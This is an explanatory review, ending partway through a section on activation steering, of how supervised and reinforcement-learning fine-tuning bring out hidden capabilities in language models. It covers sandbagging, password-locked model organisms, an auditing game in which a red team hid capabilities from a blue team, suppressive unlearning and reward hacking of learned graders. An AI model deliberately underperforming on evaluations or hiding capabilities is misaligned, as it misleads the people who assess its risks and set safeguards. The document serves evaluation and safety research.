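# Supervised and Reinforcement-Learning Fine-Tuning for Eliciting Hidden Capabilities in Language Models

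## Hidden capabilities and the two ways of training them out

Capability elicitation means getting a language model to perform a task as well as it can. It matters most for dangerous tasks, because AI developers decide how heavily to guard a model, and whether to release it, partly by testing what it can do in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. If the model performs below its best in these tests, it looks safer than it is. The easiest way to elicit a capability is to write a better prompt. A stronger method is fine-tuning, in which the evaluator trains the finished model further on the task before testing it. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The evaluator can train the model on worked examples or on scored attempts, and the choice can greatly affect the result.

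Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, used both supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning on Nemotron-3-Nano, a small NVIDIA model. They tested it on the six problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school pupils with a maximum score of 600 points.

| Training before the test | Score with one attempt per problem |
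|---|---|
| None | 21.7% |
| Scored attempts only | 24.9% |
| Worked examples only | 46.7% |
| Worked examples, then scored attempts | 48.5% |

The table doesn't show which score is the model's capability, because each row reflects the effort behind it as well as the model. The worked examples were 1.2 million solutions from a stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which scores 55.3% on the same contest. The run on scored attempts alone used far less data, with 30 steps of about a thousand attempts each. The score can also be raised without any training. When Ficek and colleagues let the untrained model make 200 attempts at each problem and kept its best result on every part, it scored 272 points, just short of the 280 that the example-trained model earns with a single attempt.

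Which of the two methods works better can also vary by test. In *Magistral* (2025), the French company Mistral describes training a 24-billion-parameter model in the same three ways. On LiveCodeBench, a coding test, the model scored 52.2% after training on worked examples, 46.4% after training on scored attempts, and 55.8% after both. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the corresponding scores were 63.4%, 68.8% and 68.2%. Scored attempts alone thus beat worked examples on GPQA by more than five points, even though the attempts had all been at mathematics and coding problems.

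### Demonstrations and rewards

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model on worked examples, called demonstrations. Suppose the task is to write a program that finds the longest stretch of a list in which the numbers never fall. A demonstration is that problem together with a correct program, often with the reasoning that leads up to it. Training goes through the demonstration one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and slightly adjusts the weights so that the model assigns a higher probability to the demonstration's next token. After enough demonstrations, the model tends to answer new problems in the same manner. SFT never runs the model's own code, and the model learns to reproduce bugs in the demonstrations.

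Reinforcement-learning (RL) fine-tuning gives the model the same problem without a solution. The model writes a batch of programs, for example sixteen, and a grader scores each one. Ficek and colleagues used a compiler and a set of tests as the grader, giving 1 to a program that earned full credit and 0 to any other. Mistral's grader in *Magistral* runs the code on 20 tests, with a limit of four seconds for each, and gives 0.9 if the program passes them all, plus 0.1 for an answer in the required format. Training then compares each program's score with the batch average. If four of the sixteen programs pass under the 1-or-0 scheme, the average is 0.25, so each passing program scores 0.75 above it and each failing one 0.25 below. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the passing programs more likely and the failing ones less so. If all sixteen fail, every score equals the average, and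 the model learns nothing from that problem.

SFT requires good answers, so some person or model must already be able to do the task well. RL requires only a way to recognise a good answer and a model that occasionally produces one. This is an advantage when checking an answer is easier than producing it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, for instance, the player has to break into a practice computer system and retrieve a hidden string, but checking that the string is right takes no skill. When a model may be better at a task than anyone who could write demonstrations for it, the evaluator may have to rely on recognising good work.

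### Exhibiting, possessing and hiding a capability

To say what such training brings out, one needs some notion of a capability that is there before it shows. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, offer one, which they call informal. A model *exhibits* a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs for the task. It *possesses* the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt, where "reasonable" rules out prompts that effectively supply the capability themselves. Their example is translating single words from French to English. An instruction to answer as a professional translator would is a reasonable prompt. A prompt with a French–English dictionary pasted into it isn't. (There is plenty of ground in between, such as a prompt with a chapter of a textbook in it, and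 the definition leaves that to judgement.)

A capability is *hidden* from someone if the model has it but that person doesn't know a prompt that brings it out. The same capability can therefore be hidden from an outside auditor but not from the developer. Showing that a model lacks a capability is also hard, because that would mean ruling out every reasonable prompt, including ones nobody has thought of.

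Under this definition, a model possesses a capability only if a prompt can elicit it. A capability that appears only after fine-tuning doesn't count, however little fine-tuning it took. Greenblatt and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out what a user with access to the weights could get by training. They chose the definition to cover what a person could misuse through a company's interface, or what a misaligned model could do by itself.

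Anyone can download a model with open weights and modify it. Developers of earlier open models estimated possible harm by measuring how often the model refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these figures describe only the released version, which a determined attacker would change. Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss, they therefore played the attacker and trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker who has technical expertise, can collect specialised data, and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but not enough to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states the general rule that the assessment of an open release should include tests of a reasonable range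 of ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model.

The evaluator of an open model therefore needs a wider definition of capability, roughly the best performance someone could get from the weights by prompting, training or adding tools within a given budget. The definition must include a budget because, with unlimited data and computing power, someone could use any set of weights as a starting point for building a different model. In this wider sense, the 46.7% in the Olympiad table counts as a capability of Nemotron-3-Nano for anyone who can obtain 1.2 million good solutions and the use of 64 high-end processors. The table doesn't show whether the untrained model had this capability in the narrow sense, since it gives no evidence of a prompt that would elicit it. The wider definition also suits hosted models that customers may fine-tune and models whose weights might be stolen.

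### Why a capability stays hidden

The most ordinary cause is a poor prompt. Scores depend on wording, the format of questions and answers, and sometimes details that should be irrelevant. For example, Greenblatt and colleagues cite a finding that some models gave worse answers to users who said they were uneducated.

Refusals are another common cause, and they can reduce a score to zero. On a biology test with long written answers, the released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it declined to respond, so the score didn't measure what the model knew. After RL that rewarded compliance and correct work, the model exceeded the human expert baseline on the same test. Wallace and colleagues attribute the gains from their biology training partly to the end of refusals and partly to a real increase in ability.

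Developers can also hide a capability while trying to remove it. "Unlearning" is training that aims to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, but shallow forms of it seem only to suppress the knowledge, which the right prompt can still elicit. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) lists this as one way a developer could make a model underperform by mistake. The paper also describes a less obvious way, which is training a model to stop refusing. This may remove only the open refusals, and the model may learn to give subtly bad answers instead.

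A developer facing regulation also has a motive to deliberately make its model look weak to an auditor, much as Volkswagen made its diesel cars look clean during emissions tests. Fabien Roger of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in *Password-locked models* (2023) that an auditor who can only send prompts to such a model can't work out what it is capable of. Fine-tuning is a limited remedy. In a post that accompanies their joint paper, Roger and Greenblatt say they think a company intent on hiding capabilities could probably rig the fine-tuning as well.

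Finally, a model might deliberately perform below its ability on a test, which is called "sandbagging". For example, it could recognise a test of dangerous skills and give plausible but poor answers. As of December 2025, Taylor and colleagues judged that frontier models already had many of the prerequisites, since they could behave differently under evaluation and lower their performance to match a weaker system's. The researchers thought that models of that time would probably not get past even basic monitoring. The concern is about later models, which may be able to underperform without first reasoning in readable text.

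### Password-locked models

All of these causes produce a low score, and so does plain inability. If fine-tuning raises a score from 20% to 40%, the evaluator can't tell whether 40% is the model's full ability or half of it, and so can't tell how well the fine-tuning worked. Testing an elicitation method therefore requires a model whose hidden ability is known in advance.

A password-locked model is built for this purpose. For their coding task, Greenblatt and colleagues began with a capable model, DeepSeek-Coder with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on good solutions. They also trained a much smaller model, Pythia-1B, to imitate those solutions, so that it made honest but mostly bad attempts. Then they trained the capable model on a mixture. If the prompt contained the password, the target was an answer from the strong model. If it didn't, the target was an answer from the weak one.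 In symbols, with x for a problem, the training pairs are

- (x, weak answer to x)
- (password + x + password, strong answer to x)

The resulting model codes well when the prompt contains the password and otherwise performs like a much smaller model. The password can be any phrase, and for one of the mathematics models it is "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!"

The experimenter now tries to elicit the ability without using the password, and knows what there is to find. Krasheninnikov (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation*, a talk on the same work, names this as the main attraction: the capability is certainly present, so success and failure are both visible. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) uses convenient names for the quantities. The *topline* is the accuracy with the password, the *suppressed level* is the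 accuracy without it, and the *gap* is the difference. A natural score for an elicitation method is the share of the gap that it closes on questions held out from training:

(elicited accuracy − suppressed level) ÷ (topline − suppressed level)

If a locked model scores 60% with the password and 10% without it, and fine-tuning raises the score without the password to 50%, the method has recovered four fifths of the hidden performance.

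Taylor and colleagues required each locked model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, by a statistically significant margin, and they barred passwords that gave any hint about how to solve the task. Without those conditions, the measurement would be unreliable, because a locked model might have lost the ability or the password might help it solve the task. Password locking has since become a standard tool. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) counts it as one of two established protocols for studying sandbagging, along with prompting the model to underperform.

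A few good demonstrations are often enough to recover the hidden capabilities of password-locked models, while RL is less reliable. It is unclear how well these results apply to capabilities that are hidden naturally. A password is a simple condition, whereas a real model might hold back for reasons that depend on context in more complicated ways. Locked models are also trained on many examples of excellent work, which may make the ability to produce it easier to recover. For similar reasons, Taylor and colleagues warn that capabilities may be easier to elicit from locked models than from models that sandbag because of their own goals. Locked models may therefore be an easy test, which would make a method's failure on them more informative than its success.

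### Why an elicited score is a lower bound

Outside the laboratory, an evaluator has no password and no topline, only the best score from some prompts and perhaps a few training runs. The model's capability in the wider sense is the best score that any method within the budget could reach. The evaluator's score is therefore a lower bound on that capability, provided it reflects real work and not luck or leaked answers. Even a respectable score can be far below what the model can do. After both kinds of training, Nemotron-3-Nano earned 291 points with one attempt per problem, but the same weights earned 468 with five rounds of revision in response to the contest's scoring.

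For the narrower question of what capabilities the original model has, a fine-tuned score is neither an upper nor a lower bound. It may be lower than the best prompt would reach, or too high because fine-tuning can teach a model new skills, as Roger noted in *Password-locked models*. An evaluator therefore has to say which of the two questions the score is meant to answer.

Elicitation can fall short even when the model isn't scheming. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* gives some reasons this can happen with SFT. The model may do a task best with a strategy humans don't use, in which case imitating human demonstrations limits its performance, or the evaluator may have too few demonstrations for the training to work.

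Safeguards are hard to set when evaluations give only a lower bound on a model's capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that safeguards must at least cover the capabilities evaluators have demonstrated, and must go further by an unknown margin. Comparisons between models have the same problem, because one model's lower bound may be much further below its true capability than another's. Wallace and colleagues compared their fully trained gpt-oss with rival open models they had not trained, and they acknowledge that this understates the rivals' worst-case capabilities.

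## Why demonstrations and rewards reach different capabilities

Unlike SFT, RL depends on the model's own successes. This matters for hidden capabilities because the known prompts bring them out rarely or poorly.

### One answer, two gradients

Take a problem with a single correct answer y, and let p(y) be the probability that the model gives it. Both methods change the weights in small steps, and each step follows a gradient (written ∇), which is the direction in which some quantity rises fastest, together with its rate of increase. In SFT the quantity is log p(y), the logarithm of the demonstration's probability. In RL it is the average reward. If y earns 1 and every other answer earns 0, the average reward is just p(y). The gradient of log p(y) equals the gradient of p(y) divided by p(y), so the two steps are

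- SFT: ∇ log p(y)
- RL: ∇ p(y) = p(y) × ∇ log p(y)

The supervised and RL steps point in the same direction, but the RL step is scaled down by p(y), the model's probability of producing the answer y. The RL step is therefore half the size of the supervised step when the model finds the answer in half of its attempts, which is plenty to learn from, but only a millionth of the size when the model finds it once in a million attempts.

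Most problems have many correct answers, so RL depends on the total probability of all the answers the grader accepts. A model may write a correct program 30% of the time even though any particular program is extremely unlikely, since the same solution can be written in many ways. SFT trains on one particular text, but that text's tiny probability doesn't prevent learning. The logarithm turns a product of token probabilities into a sum, so each token of the demonstration provides its own training signal. RL usually scores the finished answer and applies that one score to every token.

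Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023) proved more generally, in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, that the RL gradient for a problem shrinks towards zero whenever the model's answers all earn nearly the same reward, whatever that reward is. A model that gets the same partial credit on every attempt therefore learns as little from RL as one that always fails. To rule out unlucky sampling as the cause, they built classification tasks with so few possible answers that they could compute the gradient exactly. RL still failed to reach a high reward in reasonable time on examples where the model initially gave the correct label a very low probability, while SFT quickly reached the maximum.

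Razin and colleagues also showed that, in a simplified linear model with a small probability of success p, RL training time grows at least in proportion to 1/p, while SFT training time grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/p. If p falls from one in a thousand to one in a million, the bound for RL grows a thousandfold and the bound for SFT only doubles. The proof doesn't cover real language models, and the ones in the experiments were small even for 2023. Raising the learning rate didn't help in those experiments. The researchers had expected this because a higher rate also enlarges the steps from all the other problems in the batch.

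*On the Generalization of SFT* (Wu, Zhou et al., 2025) treats the same relation as a defect of SFT. It rewrites SFT as a kind of RL that gives a reward of 1 for reproducing the demonstration exactly, multiplied by 1/p(y). The paper argues that this weight gives unlikely answers too much influence, which makes training unstable and encourages the model to memorise. It therefore multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability. On five mathematics tests, the small model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 15.9% before training, 18.0% after ordinary SFT and 31.6% after the corrected version.

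That correction suits a model that already does the task passably. If the model rarely shows the capability, the tokens that matter may be among the unlikely ones, and multiplying by their probability brings back the factor that hinders RL. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes shrinking the update for a demonstration more when the model already solves that problem more often. Demonstrations of problems it almost never solves keep nearly their full signal, so this weighting looks better suited to elicitation.

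### Groups of attempts

In practice, RL estimates its gradient from a sample of attempts. A common way to do this is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each score with the group average, as in the earlier example, and also divides by the spread of the scores. The result is the attempt's "advantage", which decides how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely:

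advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

If four of sixteen programs pass, GRPO gives each passing program an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If only one passes, its advantage is almost 4. GRPO thus gives a rare success more weight, but only once the success has occurred. Some versions include a penalty for drifting from the original model. This penalty still produces a gradient when all the scores are equal, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, but the gradient carries no information about how to do the task.

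If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 attempts has probability 1 − p¹⁶ − (1 − p)¹⁶ of containing both a success and a failure, and so of carrying a signal.

| Success chance per attempt | RL signal relative to SFT | Groups of 16 that carry a signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 1.6% |
| 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0016% |

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run in which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a large model by RL alone. Each of the 10,400 steps used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. At a success rate of one in a million, the whole run would be expected to produce about five correct answers.

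Several refinements use the attempts more efficiently. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, discards groups with equal scores and keeps sampling until the batch is full of useful ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) argues that this is most likely to discard the hardest problems, and gives them more attempts instead. With 64 attempts and a success chance of 0.001 per attempt, the share of groups with a signal rises to 6.2%, but the evaluator still needs about a thousand attempts per success. *Distill Where You Fail* (2026) uses guidance from a teacher model to get a signal from groups in which every attempt failed, but that requires a capable teacher, which is much the same as requiring demonstrations.

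A low average success rate can make RL look less promising than it is. A model that averages 1% on a test may solve a few of the problems 30% of the time and the rest never. RL can start by training the model on those few, and what it learns there may raise its success rate on the others. An evaluator should therefore check the success rate on each problem before ruling out RL.

### Where demonstrations hold a model back

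SFT pulls the model towards the demonstration even when the model could do better by itself. DeepSeek ran RL without SFT partly because it expected human examples to limit the model's performance. RL raised the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest, from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's. This is weak evidence that RL can surpass good demonstrators, because demonstrations would come from better-than-average contestants. It does show that a model can improve greatly through rewards alone if it succeeds occasionally at the start.

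The limit on what a model can reach by training on demonstrations depends on who writes them, and it isn't exact. After training on a stronger model's solutions to programming problems, Nemotron-3-Nano came within nine points of that model's Olympiad score. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models on answers from the weaker Llama-7B, the locked models did better than Llama-7B but often fell well short of their own performance with the password.

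Correct demonstrations can also harm a model if they don't match the way it normally answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical questions with demonstrations that contained no reasoning. Its accuracy fell from 31.2% to 23.5%, and its average response shrank from 4,612 tokens to 3,273. SFT had taught it to imitate short answers, and it lost some of the reasoning it relied on.

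A second method showed that the demonstrations contained useful information. Shenfeld and colleagues put each demonstration into the prompt of a copy of the model, and had the model answer the same question without it. Training then moved the model's token probabilities towards those of the copy. Accuracy rose to 43.7%, and the responses stayed nearly as long as before. An evaluator who had tried only SFT on the same data would have reported a score 20 points lower, which was below the untrained model's score. But the method needs a model that can learn well from an example in its prompt. In a test on science questions with a 3-billion-parameter model, it did worse than SFT.

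Other work suggests that a demonstration's style can matter as much as its correctness. *Shape of Thought* (2025) trained models of at most 9 billion parameters on either correct human-written solutions or model-generated reasoning that always ended in a wrong answer. The model-generated reasoning often produced the better model, partly because it was closer to what the model would have written and partly because many of its steps were sound. Paraphrasing the human solutions into a style closer to the model's own also improved the results. *Motif-2-12.7B-Reasoning* (2025) found that SFT on reasoning from gpt-oss lowered its model's coding scores. The paper suggests, but doesn't establish, that the way gpt-oss breaks problems into steps clashed with the model's habits.

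Greenblatt and colleagues found the same thing with a hidden capability in one of their tasks, explaining what is wrong with a piece of code. SFT on good reference explanations never brought the locked model up to its level with the password, however many examples they used. SFT on explanations from the strong model that the locked model had learned to imitate came very close to that level. Both used the same method, so the shortfall came from the demonstrations, which the model apparently couldn't fit well.

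RL avoids this mismatch because every answer it trains on comes from the model itself. Taylor and colleagues therefore suggest RL when SFT on another model's demonstrations might disrupt a reasoning model's style. But RL preserves that style only as far as the reward allows. DeepSeek's RL-only model wrote longer answers as training went on, and it mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, which the grader didn't penalise. For the released model, DeepSeek began training with thousands of readable demonstrations and added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance.

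### Expert iteration and DPO

*DeepSeekMath* describes all of these methods as the same basic update, ∇ log p(y), with two choices left open: where the answers come from and what number multiplies the update. SFT takes answers from a demonstrator and multiplies every update by 1. GRPO takes them from the current model and multiplies by a positive or negative advantage. Two simpler methods fall in between, and Greenblatt and colleagues used both for their experiments without demonstrations. (They also tried PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, but had difficulty getting it to work.)

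In expert iteration, the model attempts many problems, the best attempts are used for SFT, and the process repeats with the improved model. In each round, Greenblatt and colleagues sampled 640 attempts and trained on the best 64, choosing at random among ties. If each attempt has a 0.3 chance of success, about 192 succeed, and all 64 training examples are correct. If the chance is 0.001, fewer than one succeeds on average, so nearly all of the 64 are randomly chosen failures. The training step is ordinary SFT, but like RL, the method needs the model to succeed sometimes at the start, because the model has to supply its own demonstrations.

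Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of answers to the same problem. It makes the better answer more likely relative to the worse one, without needing a numerical score for either. Greenblatt and colleagues sampled two attempts per problem and used only the pairs where one passed and the other failed. If each attempt passes with probability p, a problem yields such a pair with probability 2p(1 − p), which is 42% when p is 0.3 and 0.2% when p is 0.001. In iterated DPO, the improved model generates new pairs for each round. Fresh samples seem to help, at least late in training. *DeepSeekMath* reports that fine-tuning on correct answers from the current model eventually did much better than fine-tuning on correct answers from the original one.

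### Choosing a method

The choice between supervised and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning depends on whether the evaluator has good demonstrations or a reliable grader. Good demonstrations are correct, come from someone with at least the level of skill the evaluator is looking for, and take a form the model can follow. A reliable grader is hard for the model to satisfy without doing the task. For reasoning problems, DeepSeek graded only with fixed rules, such as checking a final answer or running tests, because it had found that learned graders are prone to reward hacking in long training runs.

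Researchers have to measure a model's success rate before RL training. If the model fails all 1,000 attempts at a problem, its true success rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, about 5% of groups of 16 attempts would contain a success for RL to learn from, so a longer run might work.

When the evaluator has both demonstrations and a grader, a little SFT can raise the success rate enough for RL to improve it further. Running RL alone is still worthwhile as a comparison, because it produced Mistral's best score on the GPQA science questions. When the evaluator has neither, Taylor and colleagues suggest training on other tasks that the evaluator can check, in the hope that the improvement carries over. In their tests, this failed when a model was underperforming only on selected tasks, so a low score in the last row of the table is poor evidence that the model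 lacks the capability.

| Good demonstrations? | Reliable grader? | Some initial success? | Favoured method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | SFT followed by RL, with RL alone as a comparison |
| Yes | Yes | No | SFT until some attempts succeed, then RL |
| Yes | No | Yes or no | SFT, if possible on demonstrations close to the model's own style |
| No | Yes | Yes | RL, including expert iteration or DPO |
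| No | Yes | No | Easier problems, many more attempts or imperfect demonstrations to get the first successes, then RL |
| No | No | Yes or no | Neither directly; better prompts, and training on related tasks that have a grader |

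## Eliciting with demonstrations

An evaluator who has good demonstrations will usually begin with SFT, partly because it takes little compute. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments, an SFT run on a 7-billion-parameter model took about one hour on a single high-end processor, and an RL run took about three.

### The procedure

The evaluator first collects tasks that resemble the test and splits them between training and testing. Greenblatt and colleagues used 30% of each dataset for elicitation, 20% for the final test, and the other half to build the locked models. Their mathematics dataset had 12,500 problems, so the elicitation and test sets were both still large. A test of hacking skill may be far smaller. Taylor and colleagues used 78 exercises from InterCode CTF, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges. A score near 50% on 78 exercises has a standard error of almost 6 percentage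 points, and the error grows with every exercise moved to training. The evaluator could keep the whole test by taking the training tasks from elsewhere. But a model may hide a capability on the test's tasks and show it on slightly different ones, in which case training on those may change nothing.

The evaluator next needs demonstrations. For multiple-choice questions, the answer key provides them for free, though each one is only a letter. For longer tasks, a stronger model can write them. Greenblatt and colleagues used GPT-4's solutions to coding and mathematics problems, and Taylor and colleagues used transcripts from one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models. If the model being evaluated is itself the strongest available, the evaluator has to pay experts or settle for a weaker demonstrator. Taylor and colleagues limited their auditors to sixteen demonstrations because, in a real audit, people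 might have to write each one by hand.

The evaluator then trains the model on the demonstrations in repeated passes, because a single pass over a handful of examples barely changes the weights. For sets of k demonstrations, with k below 256, Greenblatt and colleagues tried 256/k, 512/k and 1,024/k passes, so a single demonstration was repeated between 256 and 1,024 times. For larger sets they tried one, two and four passes. They used a very small learning rate, 0.0000015 for long answers and a tenth of that for multiple choice. With so much repetition, the model may memorise the examples and learn nothing general from them. The evaluator also chooses between training all the weights and using LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. LoRA needs less memory but sometimes recovers less of the hidden capability.

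During training, the evaluator saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and has to choose one. An early checkpoint may still hide the capability, and a late one may have lost other skills. Greenblatt and colleagues chose the number of passes with the best average score over three runs, and Taylor and colleagues chose the checkpoint with the largest gain. Both groups based the choice on scores from the test itself, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance. A separate validation set avoids this problem but uses up still more items.

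Finally, the evaluator tests the chosen checkpoint on the items set aside at the start. One training run isn't enough when there are few demonstrations. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, SFT on four demonstrations brought Qwen3-32B to an average of 77% on a set of school science questions, but the standard deviation over five runs was 32 points. An evaluator who trained once might have seen almost no recovery. The spread generally shrank with eight and sixteen demonstrations, so the evaluator can get a more reliable result by using either more demonstrations or more runs. Each extra run requires testing as well as training, and in the experiments on long answers by Greenblatt and colleagues, testing took more computing than training.

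### How few demonstrations are enough

The first evidence that a few demonstrations can be enough to elicit a hidden capability came from the password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues. They locked models of about 7 billion parameters on four main tasks: writing programs, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, and answering questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to virology.

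On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 did little better than four. On MMLU, recovering as much took a few hundred. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a complete program or proof gives the model more information about the desired behaviour than a single letter does, and is also harder to memorise. The MMLU prompts already included one correctly answered question, but the locking had trained the models to do badly despite it. Training on the same kind of example still recovered most of the hidden performance.

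Code explanations were the exception among the long answers. Their shortfall probably comes from both the way the researchers set the topline and the poor fit of the demonstrations. The researchers had trained the strong model on the reference explanations and then improved it with repeated rounds of DPO, so the topline was higher than imitating the references could reach. An evaluator therefore can't conclude that demonstrations have elicited a model's full capability just because adding more no longer raises its score.

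The models trained on Llama-7B's answers also fell short of their toplines, but they beat their teacher, probably because its mistakes were hard to imitate. This advantage shrank when the researchers built models that had already learned to imitate a middling demonstrator in response to a second password. Those models matched the demonstrator's accuracy faster and more closely. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that the shortfall matters for real audits. Anthropic's 2024 evaluation of Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities used fine-tuning on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and a low score after such training is weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

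The researchers also ran a control in which they trained the locked model on bad answers from the weak model it imitated. These answers contain nothing that should unlock the model, but accuracy still rose slightly on two of the four tasks. Any training seems to weaken a lock a little. The effect was much smaller than the gains from good demonstrations and was strongest with four times as many training passes, so it explains only a small part of the main result. However, it is a reason to distrust a gain of a few points after very long training.

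An evaluator may have demonstrations for only some of the subjects in a test. To imitate this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on 512 demonstrations from a single domain, such as algebra or the easier mathematics problems, and tested them on the others. In mathematics, this worked as well as training on every domain. A model locked on both coding and mathematics also improved on both after training on one. On MMLU, the results varied by subject but were usually close to those from training on all subjects. Even models with a different password for each domain mostly recovered, although these locks were weaker to begin with. The researchers suggest that "give correct answers" is a more natural rule for a model to learn than "give correct answers in biology".

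All these models underperformed in every domain the researchers tested. The study by the UK government's AI Security Institute included a harder case, a model that underperforms on only one kind of task.

### The auditing game

In a study published in December 2025, Taylor and colleagues at the Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic set up a contest between two teams of three or four people. The red team prepared ten "model organisms", some of which it had trained to underperform on certain tests. Five were used in a practice round and five in the final. The blue team had to identify which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

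In the practice round, the blue team caught one of the two sandbagging models, moderately suspected the other and accused none of the benign ones. In the harder final round, the two sandbagging models, Cedar and Oak, were both versions of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct that performed like a much smaller Llama model unless they received a password. Cedar underperformed on most tests, while Oak underperformed only on the InterCode capture-the-flag exercises. The other tests were GPQA, the BIG-Bench Hard reasoning puzzles, the BigCodeBench coding test, and tic-tac-toe against a perfect opponent. The remaining three models were benign.

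The blue team spent up to 160 person-hours on the models without training them, then up to 80 more with training allowed. In the second phase, for each model and task, it ran many passes of SFT on a single transcript of Claude solving a problem that the model had struggled with. The team expected one example to be enough to unlock a sandbagging model but too little to improve a benign one. To win, it had to assign a sandbagging probability of at least 90% to Cedar and Oak and at most 50% to the others.

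| Model | Actual behaviour | Blue team's probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbags on most tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbags on InterCode only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

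The team changed its mind about Cedar after training it. On each test, training on the single demonstration raised Cedar's score above the level it reached with the password, and the gains were larger on tests where Cedar had been hiding more of its ability. The gains also carried over between tasks. Training on one GPQA transcript raised Cedar's score by 17 points on InterCode and by 41 points on tic-tac-toe, where it reached 100%. Transcripts from every task except tic-tac-toe produced strong gains on other tests.

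Access to training led the blue team to a worse verdict on Oak. The team ran out of time before it could train any model on tasks that involve tools, such as InterCode. It trained Oak on reasoning puzzles and coding instead, saw no improvement on InterCode, and dropped its correct suspicion of the model. When the researchers later trained Oak on one InterCode transcript, its InterCode score rose by about 35 points. Training on a BIG-Bench Hard transcript raised its score on that kind of puzzle by 7 points but did not improve its InterCode score. Oak wasn't hiding any ability on the puzzles, so a good answer was consistent with how it already behaved, and training on one probably didn't push it to behave differently elsewhere. Transfer between tasks is therefore useful evidence when it appears, but its absence doesn't rule out hidden capabilities.

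Oak's 35-point gain is also hard to interpret, because the password restores only 13 points. By the share-of-the-gap measure, one demonstration recovered about 270% of the hidden performance, so most of the gain must have come from something other than removing the lock. The benign models improved too. Baobab gained 10 points on GPQA after one demonstration, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. The team's trusted reference, a small Llama model, gained 10 points on part of BIG-Bench Hard, and gained the same amount there after training on a coding transcript. A model can evidently underperform for ordinary reasons, and one good example removes some of the shortfall whether or not the shortfall was deliberate.

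On tic-tac-toe, most models rose to nearly 100% after one demonstration. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could repeat the winning moves from the demonstration. A high score on such a test could therefore reflect either skill or memory. An evaluator can find this flaw in advance by checking whether copying a demonstration would score well on the other items.

The blue team also trained the models to comply with harmful requests, a method that requires no demonstrations of the test. They hoped this would remove hidden underperformance along with open refusals. Refusals fell almost to zero, but no model's test scores improved, and most got worse. Other researchers had succeeded with this method on locked models, but Taylor and colleagues point out that earlier work often used requests much closer to the subject of the tests, which would make the training more like ordinary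 SFT on the task.

SFT did better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. To detect sandbagging, the blue team had to tell Cedar's gains from Baobab's, and it had no reliable way to do so. An evaluator who only wants to know what a model can do doesn't need to tell them apart and can count both. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on the evaluation tasks before measuring dangerous capabilities. The study's evidence for this is consistent but narrow, because it had one blue team, the sandbagging models in the final came from a single base model, and all the tests had clear right answers.

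### Fine-tuning compared with other methods

In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues compared three ways of eliciting hidden capabilities: prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters a model's internal state while it runs. According to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, they found that prompting and fine-tuning could both elicit hidden answers to multiple-choice questions, only fine-tuning worked on code generation, and steering failed on both. Hofstätter and colleagues recommended fine-tuning.

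The reference-grafting paper disputes the part about steering. At each layer, a model represents the text as a long list of numbers, its activations. Researchers can record these when the model performs well and when it underperforms, and take the average difference as a direction, v. Ordinary steering adds some multiple of v to the activations. Grafting sets their position along v to the value it has when the model performs well. If h stands for the activations, v has length 1 and t is that value, the edit is

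h → h − (h·v)v + t·v

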